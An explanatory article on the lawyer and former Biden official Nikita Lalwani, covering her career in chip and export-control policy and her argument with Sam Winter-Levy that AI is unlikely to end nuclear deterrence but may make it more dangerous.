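# Nikita Lalwani: national security career and work on AI and nuclear deterrence

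## Who Nikita Lalwani is, and her path through journalism and law

Nikita Lalwani is an American lawyer and former White House official who writes about emerging technology and national security. She practices at the law firm Jenner & Block and is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. During the Biden administration she held two posts dealing with semiconductors, AI and competition with China. She is not the British novelist of the same name.

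People who follow AI risk are most likely to know Lalwani for arguing that AI probably would not end nuclear deterrence but could make it more dangerous. She and Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie scholar who works on AI and national security, made this argument in a *Foreign Affairs* article in August 2025. They then defended it at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a large following among people worried about AI.

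### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from a nuclear attack, or from something short of one, by threatening nuclear retaliation. As Lalwani explained on the podcast, the adversary may hold back because it expects to lose too much pursuing its aims or doubts it can achieve them. It may also hold back because the punishment would outweigh any gain. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in one surprise attack has little to threaten with, however many warheads it owns. Deterrence therefore depends on a secure second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two states both have this capability, attacking first is suicidal, a condition called mutual assured destruction.

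The United States protects its second strike with a triad of nuclear forces: intercontinental ballistic missiles in hardened silos, missiles on nuclear-powered submarines that are extremely hard to find underwater, and bombers. An attacker who found a way to destroy one of these forces would still face the other two. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons only on submarines. Russia and China also use road-mobile launchers, large trucks that carry and fire nuclear missiles and survive by moving and hiding. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not put up with nuclear weapons being driven around their cities.

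Winter-Levy, drawing on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, said that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who has the stronger economy or the larger army than on who cares more and will run the greater risk of escalation. Nuclear states can still pressure one another, or even go to war, but deterrence limits coercion because a state that threatens a nuclear rival's territory or the survival of its regime risks nuclear war. His example was Russia, over which the United States has limited leverage on the matters Moscow cares about most, even though the American economy is about 15 times as large. This limit on coercion is also why he thinks AI experts should study nuclear weapons. While it holds, even a long lead in AI will not let one state dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. If AI removed it, the leading state could have an unrivaled ability to threaten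 and dominate the others.

### Journalism, law school and clerkships

Lalwani took a BA in English at Yale and an MPhil in American history at Cambridge. She then reported for the *Wall Street Journal* from New Delhi and worked in New York as a staff editor at *Foreign Affairs*, which later published her article on deterrence. She held both jobs before law school, according to Just Security's *Nikita Lalwani*, an author note from her time as a law clerk. She graduated from Yale Law School in 2020, and a law degree normally takes three years, so she probably did this work in 2017 or earlier. She has also written for publications including *The Economist*, *Foreign Policy*, the *New Yorker*, *Slate* and the *Times Literary Supplement*.

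At Yale she was Executive Articles Editor of the student-edited *Yale Law Journal* and co-president of the law school's National Security Group. She co-directed the Yale chapter of the International Refugee Assistance Project, which provides legal help to refugees. She was also a Kerry Fellow at Yale's Jackson Institute for Global Affairs, in a program led by former Secretary of State John Kerry.

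After graduating in 2020, Lalwani clerked for Judge J. Paul Oetken of the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court that covers Manhattan, and for Judge Raymond J. Lohier Jr. of the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from that court. Law clerks research cases and help draft opinions for a judge, usually for about a year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nikita Lalwani* page lists both judges without dates, but she started her first government job in 2022, which leaves about two years for both clerkships. At some point she also taught writing and foreign policy at Yale.

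None of this is training in nuclear strategy, and her government posts were in technology policy. That is no objection to the deterrence argument, but the argument has to rest on its reasoning and the specialists it draws on rather than on her own experience with nuclear forces. Winter-Levy said on the podcast that AI experts are not experts on nuclear weapons, and that nuclear experts do not necessarily keep up with the frontier of AI.

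### Early writing

Lalwani and Winter-Levy seem to have worked together before the *Foreign Affairs* article. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, credits her with two pieces, one of which carries a June 2021 photograph of a drought-stricken boat ramp at Lake Mendocino in California. The same photograph appears with an entry on Winter-Levy's Just Security page, so the two probably wrote that piece together, around four years before they wrote about nuclear weapons. Like her, he had worked as an editor at *Foreign Affairs* and written for *The Economist*.

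A better-documented early piece is Good Authority's interview *Rich people who own newspapers can shift elections. Israel shows how* (2022). Lalwani conducted it for Good Authority's predecessor, the Monkey Cage, a political science blog that the *Washington Post* hosted at the time. The text labels her questions only "NL", but Good Authority's index lists her full name and the date December 5, 2022. Columbia University's Saltzman Institute also credits her, but dates the interview to December 2021. That must be a mistake, because the interview covers the Israeli election of November 2022 and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter.

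Lalwani interviewed the political scientists Guy Grossman, Yotam Margalit and Tamar Mitts, who had studied *Israel Hayom*, a free daily newspaper that the conservative American billionaire Sheldon Adelson launched in 2007. They concluded that the paper had increased support for the right-wing Likud party and its leader, Benjamin Netanyahu. Lalwani spent much of the interview on how they had reached that conclusion. When she asked how to measure a newspaper's bias, Mitts explained that the team had scored its vocabulary against party manifestos. They counted "Judea and Samaria" as a right-wing term for the West Bank and "occupied territories" as a left-wing one. They then scored a mainstream paper the same way and compared the two.

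Lalwani also asked whether *Israel Hayom* had changed minds or merely brought more right-wing voters to the polls. Margalit said it had mostly changed minds, as readers shifted their views on particular issues and thought better of Netanyahu. Adelson was willing to spend heavily with no guarantee of a return, and placed free copies in train stations and other central spots. Within four years the paper had the largest circulation in the country. Margalit could imagine a similar investment in a local paper having a similar effect in Arizona or Nevada. That was speculation from a single case, and Grossman acknowledged that the study covered only print media in one country.

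One of Lalwani's questions was whether the study had any bearing on very rich people's control of technology companies. Grossman thought Musk's purchase of Twitter might be a similar case if the owner cared more about persuasion than profit. Mitts was more doubtful, because users write what appears on a social network and no editor shapes it. The nearest equivalent to editing is content moderation, which Mitts called very hard to enforce.

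The findings are the researchers', and Lalwani did not argue for her own position, so the interview is better evidence of her interests than of her beliefs. It appeared around the time she entered government. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nikita Lalwani* page dates her first post, at the Commerce Department, to 2022–2023, so she had started there by the end of December 2022.

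## Government posts on semiconductors and AI, and work since 2025

Both of Lalwani's government jobs dealt with semiconductors, the chips that AI systems run on. At the Commerce Department, she helped set up an office that paid companies to make chips in the United States. Later, on the National Security Council staff at the White House, her work included the export controls that keep the best American chips out of China.

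### The CHIPS Program Office, 2022–2023

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to encourage companies to build factories in the United States. The Commerce Department created the CHIPS Program Office to award the $39 billion. A sister office handled the other $11 billion, for chip research and development, according to Semafor's *Top Biden science and tech official on Trump, China*.

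The government treated chips as a security matter largely because of Taiwan. A former leader of the program told the newsletter Statecraft that American production of the most advanced chips had fallen to zero. The former leader also said that Taiwan made all leading-edge logic chips, the processors that matter most for AI, though Samsung makes a small share in South Korea. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a war or blockade there could cut the United States off from the hardware it needs for AI.

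The incentives were mostly grants. Companies had found it cheaper to build chip factories in Asia, so the office offered to pay part of the cost of building in America. It first published a notice of funding opportunity, which explained which projects qualified and how officials would judge them. Companies then applied, and the office examined their plans and finances, negotiated an amount with each, and paid it out as the project reached agreed milestones. In September 2022 a White House official, Sameera Fazili, said that about $30 billion was for the most advanced chips and about $10 billion for current ones (Voice of Muscatine, *CHIPS for America program to benefit ag, rural communities*, 2022).

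Congress also attached conditions, known as guardrails. A company that took the money generally had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. After leaving the office, its director for national security, Ben Schwartz, discussed the guardrails in ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security*.

Lalwani was senior advisor to the director, Michael Schmidt, whose appointment the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS for America Leadership* (2022). The same announcement put Ronnie Chatterji in charge of coordinating the program from the White House, together with the National Security Council and other bodies. The council was therefore involved in the program well before Lalwani went to work there.

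On February 17, 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the office within the Commerce Department, named Lalwani in a release titled *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces CHIPS for America Leaders and Staff*. The release introduced 15 people, many with long careers in finance or the chip industry. The chief investment officer had spent nearly 25 years at the private equity firm KKR, and the chief economist came from the chipmaker SK Hynix. Lalwani was less than three years out of law school and came to the office from her clerkships.

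The Carnegie Endowment credits her with helping to establish the office, and no biography describes her duties in more detail. The timing of the office's awards fits that description. It published its first notice of funding opportunity in February 2023 and announced its first preliminary award, to the defense company BAE Systems, that December. It awarded $34 billion in under two and a half years, according to the Statecraft interview, but nearly all of that came after the year Lalwani left.

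The years for both government posts come from *Behind the Global Race for AI Dominance*, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' web page for a podcast on which she was a guest. It gives no months, so the gap between the two jobs could have been anywhere from a few days to more than a year. None of her biographies mentions other work in between.

### The National Security Council, 2024–2025

The president and the heads of the main departments settle foreign and security policy in the National Security Council. Its staff works in directorates, each responsible for a region or a subject. Directors on this staff are working-level officials, not heads of directorates. They follow a set of issues, write memos for their superiors and try to bring the departments to a common position. For example, the Commerce Department issues export control rules, but the State, Defense and Energy Departments also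 have a say, and the council's staff helps them agree.

A senior director runs each National Security Council (NSC) directorate. Tarun Chhabra ran the one for technology and national security, according to his Council on Foreign Relations biography, *Tarun Chhabra*. He had been a director on the NSC staff under President Obama and then a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lalwani's biographies do not name her supervisor, but her title, director for technology and national security, places her in his directorate. She covered semiconductors, AI, export controls and other parts of the technology competition with China. She must have left by January 20, 2025, when the Biden administration ended, because the Carnegie Endowment says she held the job during that administration.

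The administration made several major decisions on AI and chips in its last months, but no source credits any of them to Lalwani. She may not yet have started by October 2024, when Biden signed the first of them.

**The national security memorandum on AI.** In National Security Memorandum 25, Biden told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI models faster, under new rules for testing them and managing their risks. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models before release. An accompanying framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

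On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded it along with its "associated guidance". That guidance would include the framework. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials justified the change by calling Biden's memorandum outdated and blaming it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

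That contrast is slightly overstated, since Biden also wanted faster adoption and Trump still requires testing and holds commanders accountable. The difference on nuclear weapons is harder to judge. The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention them, but he also ordered a classified annex and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so a similar prohibition may exist elsewhere.

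**The AI diffusion rule.** The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing requirements to most of the world. The rule aimed to control advanced technology, promote American products and gain leverage for deals with other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Such export controls are meant to preserve an American lead in AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy later examined how much that lead would matter against a nuclear-armed rival.

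One of the clearer explanations of the rule is Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert for the law firm's clients that Lalwani co-wrote in May 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** 18 allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips with almost no restriction.
- **Tier 2:** Most other countries could buy chips up to a cap. The cap could rise if the companies supplying the computing power met strict security and reporting standards, or if the country's government reached an understanding with Washington.
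- **Tier 3:** Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none.

Companies from Tier 1 countries could get permission to build beyond the caps in Tier 2, but they had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1.

The Commerce Department also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. The weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power could not go to Tier 3. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in Tier 1 could store them, and only in data centers that met strict security standards. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

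On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to repeal it. Critics, including seven Republican senators, had argued that the rule burdened American companies and would push other countries toward cheap Chinese technology.

Formal repeal took much longer. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft replacement without giving a reason, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). Two months later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Biden rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to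 Congress.

A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries. It extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials feared that buyers would divert chips, but generally exempts sales there to companies with headquarters in the United States. It also covers data centers abroad that rent significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The same package seems to have formally repealed the diffusion rule, judging by *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter.

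The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, normally writes export rules itself.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department also issued the foundry rule, which told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips were subject to export controls unless an approved company had designed them. This made it harder for a Chinese firm to order AI chips through an intermediary. The Trump administration kept this rule and tightened it in November 2026 by leaving factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption, Morrison Foerster reports.

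### Jenner & Block and the Carnegie Endowment

Lalwani had joined Jenner & Block by May 21, 2025, the date of the alert on the diffusion rule. She is an associate and advises clients on national security, human rights and emerging technology. She belongs to the firm's AI task force and its Critical and Emerging Technologies practice. The practice was new that spring, and its founding co-chair, Aaron Cooper, wrote the alert with her. Cooper had just returned to the firm from the National Security Council, as Jenner & Block (2025) announced in April.

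Lalwani's practice at Jenner & Block helps companies comply with export controls and other security regulations, test risky products under legal privilege and prepare for government investigations, according to the firm's *Critical and Emerging Technologies*. Its fields include AI, chip design and manufacturing, and cloud computing, so it advises the kinds of companies that her old office's policies affected. The firm does not name her own clients.

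In the alert, she and Cooper advised companies not to assume that repeal would loosen chip export controls generally. They argued that the problems behind the rule remained, since China was reportedly still smuggling chips and trying to develop advanced models. They listed several forms a replacement might take, including a stricter worldwide system, direct deals between governments, and targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots. The last is fairly close to what the administration adopted in November 2026. They presented these as possibilities rather than forecasts, but their warning against expecting a general loosening held up. Because the alert is advice published in a law firm's name, it is weaker evidence of her personal views than the articles she has signed as a scholar.

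In July 2025 the firm announced that she would speak at the Summer Institute on Law and AI, a five-day event in Airlie, Virginia, hosted by the Institute for Law & AI. The program covered liability and insurance for harm from AI, the regulation of computing power, and the role of existing institutions, according to Jenner & Block's *Steven Arango and Nikita Lalwani to Speak at Summer Institute*, which does not give her topic. She also discussed chips and export controls on *Deep Dish*, the Chicago Council's podcast, probably that month, since the episode description mentions European Union leaders visiting Beijing.

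She is a nonresident scholar in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs program. Nonresident scholars are not based at the think tank full time, so the position is compatible with a job at a law firm. Carnegie does not give a start date. The firm's July 2025 announcement does not mention the affiliation, so it may have begun later, though short professional biographies often omit such roles.

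Lalwani may have left Jenner & Block, but the evidence is weak. A copy of the alert on another organization's website credits Cooper and Lalwani, while a later copy from the firm's site credits only Cooper. Firms sometimes remove the names of lawyers who have left, but this could equally be an editing change. Carnegie still listed her as an associate at the firm in September 2026, and as of early December 2026 there was no public announcement of a departure or a new job.

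| Post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter, *Wall Street Journal*, New Delhi | Undated; before law school | NIST; Just Security |
| Staff editor, *Foreign Affairs*, New York | Undated; before law school | NIST; Just Security |
| Teacher of writing and foreign policy, Yale | Undated | Carnegie Endowment |
| Law clerk to Judge Oetken and to Judge Lohier | Undated; between 2020 and 2022 | NIST |
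| Senior advisor to the director, CHIPS Program Office | 2022–2023; months not given | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| Interval between the government posts | Length unknown; no job listed | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| Director for technology and national security, National Security Council | 2024–2025; months not given | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| Associate, Jenner & Block | Start undated; there by May 2025, still listed September 2026 | Cooper and Lalwani; Carnegie Endowment |
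| Nonresident scholar, Carnegie Endowment | Start undated; still listed September 2026 | Carnegie Endowment |

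## The article with Sam Winter-Levy: can AI defeat a nuclear arsenal?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy published *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025. Neither appears to have explained publicly how they came to write it together. Both had been staff editors at the magazine, but their biographies don't give dates, so it is unclear whether they worked there at the same time. Both are also affiliated with Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs program, and they probably wrote the 2021 Just Security piece together.

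Winter-Levy is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and an adjunct lecturer at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to Just Security. He has a doctorate in politics from Princeton, where he studied the costs and benefits of proxy warfare, according to his Carnegie biography. In the months before the article, he wrote mainly about chip exports and AI deals with Gulf states. So he has more training in security studies than Lalwani, but he too came to nuclear weapons from technology policy. Luisa Rodriguez recorded a podcast interview with them on November 24, 2025, and 80,000 Hours posted it the following March. In it, both relied on specialists for many technical points and named them.

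### What an AI lead can and cannot buy

Winter-Levy (2025) summarized the article on Bluesky on August 7. He and Lalwani were responding to the idea that winning the AI race will give one state unchallenged global dominance. He wrote that the winner would first have to undercut nuclear deterrence, which is "no small feat".

On the podcast, Winter-Levy cited North Korea, as well as Russia, to show how nuclear weapons limit coercion. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. States have had little success using sanctions, cyberattacks or information operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents, and he expected that to continue while deterrence lasts, though he accepted that new technologies might bypass nuclear weapons.

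Two academics had made much the same argument in March 2025, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025). They considered a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They wrote that the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate.

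Goldstein and Salib also discussed the limits of deterrence. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. Similarly, a state with far better AI might win proxy wars even if all its rivals kept their arsenals. If the United States lost the AI race, they argued, it could still defend its own territory but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Such large losses are compatible with Lalwani and Winter-Levy's thesis, but only because they use "dominance" narrowly to mean dictating to a nuclear-armed rival on its core interests.

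Whether AI could break deterrence is partly a technical question. Lalwani listed three ways a state could defeat a rival's second strike: destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the command and communications networks (NC3) that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defenses strong enough that the rival could not credibly threaten retaliation.

### Destroying every weapon at once

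Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar is of little use against them because seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation. Navies therefore rely mostly on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and it arrives distorted. Submarines are also designed to be quiet, and shipping is making the ocean noisier. Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles.

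AI could help find submarines by combining clues that are too faint to be useful separately. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement may leave a slight wake that satellite radar can pick up. Software could merge these signals with sonar, intercepted communications and human intelligence, while underwater drones patrolled for more signals. Winter-Levy added that AI might help an attacker hack the systems a navy uses to track and communicate with its submarines.

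He still doubted that all this would make the oceans transparent. Covering even part of them would take an enormous number of drones, and most drones can't operate for long or communicate covertly over long distances. Some sensors would have to sit in contested waters, where the other side could sabotage them. Defenders could jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, where their navies could use sensor networks to protect them. Winter-Levy cited the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

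Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Winter-Levy said this never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, rates the Navy's success higher, writing in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that it could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Even that might not have been enough, since Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

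Road-mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. Winter-Levy said the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software. In unclassified models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so the software would not have to pinpoint each truck. Because warheads are limited, shrinking that area makes a first strike more feasible.

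This also explains why Winter-Levy counted faster trucks as a countermeasure. If a launcher has driven at speed *v* for time *t* since the attacker last saw it, it could be anywhere within *vt* of that spot. On open ground that is an area of π(*vt*)², so doubling the speed quadruples the area. The effect is smaller where launchers must keep to roads. AI can reduce *t* by speeding up image analysis, but *t* also includes the flight time of the attacker's missile, unless the attacker can watch the launcher and redirect the missile in flight.

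Lalwani described other countermeasures, drawing on work by Thomas MacDonald of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Defenders could hang netting over roads or build decoys that look and behave like launchers. Both are cheap and can be used without advanced AI. In a crisis, defenders could also attack satellites to open gaps in the surveillance, though that would be provocative. Launchers already move at night or under cloud, but this is less useful against radar satellites, which work in the dark and in any weather.

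An attacker would have to destroy the submarines, launchers, silos and bombers almost simultaneously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 110 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target.

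Real failures would probably be correlated. For example, a decoy that fools the attacker's software in one place may fool it everywhere. If the chance of destroying each target stays at 99 percent, correlation makes complete success more likely. If the attacks all succeed or all fail together, the chance of complete success is 99 percent, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 110 targets survive. The attacker would also struggle to know whether 99 percent was the right figure, since nobody can rehearse a first strike against a rival's real forces.

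### Blocking the order to retaliate

American NC3 consists of more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani. They include satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, early-warning radars, command centers and the links between leaders and their forces. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI is little help against these bunkers, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Winter-Levy thought it might help more against mobile and airborne command posts and early-warning satellites. However, nuclear powers have hundreds or thousands of satellites, and the curvature of the Earth limits the range at which radar can track aircraft.

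Winter-Levy thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to defeat nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might disable early warning or disrupt launch orders. Even a delay could help if it gave the attacker time to find more submarines and launchers. But NC3 networks are probably among a state's best protected, with backups that use different software and frequencies, and defenders will have AI too. An intruder would probably need lasting access, and a defender who discovered it might think a nuclear attack was beginning. The intruder also could not safely test its malware on the real network, so it would have to use a model based on whatever it knew about a highly secret system.

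Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees that an outright hack is unlikely. He worries instead about launch on warning, the policy of firing back when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. He notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities, and argues that an attacker could use them to confuse or delay the warning or make leaders doubt it. That is easier than disabling a whole network and could be enough to stop a launch that leaders must order within minutes, though it would not stop a submarine from retaliating later.

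Even destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. Lalwani noted that British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. Winter-Levy mentioned Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the national command was destroyed. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more states might build similar systems if they feared AI. One version would launch the arsenal unless someone sent a coded signal at regular intervals. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because an accidental or rogue launch would become more likely.

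### Stopping the missiles in flight

A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, Lalwani said, a defense system would have to detect the launch, track potentially hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them. She thought American defenses would probably stop a single missile but would do much worse against a barrage. Pimpale puts the current American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing four at each incoming missile would stop it about 96 percent of the time if the misses were independent, but 11 missiles would use up the stock.

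AI could improve the predictions and speed up decisions, and it might help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors. Telling warheads from decoys is harder. Decoys imitate a warhead's radar and heat signatures and often cost much less than another interceptor. Winter-Levy explained that software would need reliable data on a rival's decoys to learn the difference. The rival has a strong incentive to hide that data and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

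Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defenses that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. President Trump had announced the Golden Dome, a large expansion of missile defense, in January 2025. No treaty now prevents Russia from responding with more warheads. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

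An attacker can also get past missile defenses by firing from unexpected directions, using hypersonic missiles that maneuver in flight, or striking the defenses themselves. Winter-Levy added that even a perfect missile defense would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a small device into enemy territory in advance.

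### Pimpale's case for cheaper weapons

Pimpale's June 2026 article in *AI Frontiers* is a serious challenge to this reasoning, though he does not mention Lalwani or Winter-Levy. They expect defenders to keep finding countermeasures, but he argues that a country far behind in AI might be unable to afford them.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralizing it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender could not win a spending race. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country by automating most of the design, testing and administrative work. The leader could then afford satellites to find submarines and launchers, and enough interceptors to stop the few missiles that survived its attack.

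In his own example, a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. He then imagines an interceptor at $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. Cheap decoys would favor the missiles further. He does write of reductions by "orders of magnitude" in his longer essay.

His evidence for the savings comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of that work free, 31 to 51 percent of their costs would remain, only a two- or threefold reduction. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production, which includes engineering but also welding, assembly and materials.

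Pimpale gives some reasons to expect savings there too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defense, where paperwork and security clearances raise costs. These reasons make a tenfold reduction conceivable, but he has not shown that it is likely.

Pimpale expects the need for physical experiments to limit how far AI can speed up weapons research, however capable it becomes. He also acknowledges that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and that tracking them would require underwater drones. Winter-Levy had raised the same obstacle, but Pimpale is more confident that AI research will overcome it.

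Pimpale's point about timing is harder to answer. Most of Lalwani and Winter-Levy's countermeasures protect weapons that are already hidden, but in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Pimpale argues that a surprise attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines, and that missiles launched from near the coast could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the situation and order a response.

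Pimpale recognizes that a worried defender could keep more of its forces on patrol, and it would probably have time to do so. His plan involves about 100,000 interceptors in space, and he estimates that the leader would need two to five years to achieve a first-strike capability. Winter-Levy argued that rivals would see such buildups and respond. Pimpale replies, in effect, that the leader would find answers to new countermeasures faster than the defender could produce them. He accepts, though, that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, and that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation. On balance, Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the better case unless the AI lead is both very large and long-lasting.

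Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could make the nuclear world less safe even if deterrence survives, because the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Winter-Levy said that faster launchers have more accidents. Letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons protects against an attack on the command system but makes a mistaken launch more likely. More warheads and decoys cost money and deepen mistrust. Pimpale expects similar effects well before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. States that fear one would have reason to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and target their rivals' satellites and chip industries.

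## Would a state use the advantage, and what should governments do?

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez asked whether a state could impose its will on others if AI overcame most of the technical obstacles and let it find all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Lalwani first challenged the premise. To be certain it had found every weapon, she said, the state would also have to be certain it had seen through every decoy and other countermeasure.

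For her second point, she imagined someone telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, or might believe it but still not be sure enough to order a splendid first strike, which nobody can test in advance. Winter-Levy added that the order would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

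Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from military history. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on deception, and the Allies could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. He argues that AGI might identify the best plan available, but that carrying it out would still be a gamble. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. However, he assumes that hiding nuclear weapons remains easier than finding them, which is the point in dispute.

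The certainty argument is also weaker in a crisis. A leader who believes waiting would be worse than striking may strike without being certain of success. In peacetime, waiting carries almost no risk, so even a small chance of failure should rule out an attack. But a leader who expects the enemy to launch within hours must choose between an imperfect first strike and absorbing the enemy's full arsenal.

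### Why better AI may also help the side that is hiding

Lalwani drew on Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, who argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its benefits for surveillance. In a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) recalls a 1996 prediction by the head of the US Air Force that by 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The prediction has not come true, because road-mobile launchers can still hide.

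Geist thinks such predictions fail for two reasons. The first is that sensors malfunction and enemies plant false information, so software needs a rule for deciding which reports to discount. It cannot learn that rule from more data, because that data may be false too.

His second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Any set of sensor readings fits many arrangements of launchers and decoys. If 100 vehicles could each be real or fake, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. More readings rule out some combinations but also require more processing, and Geist argues that the work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power.

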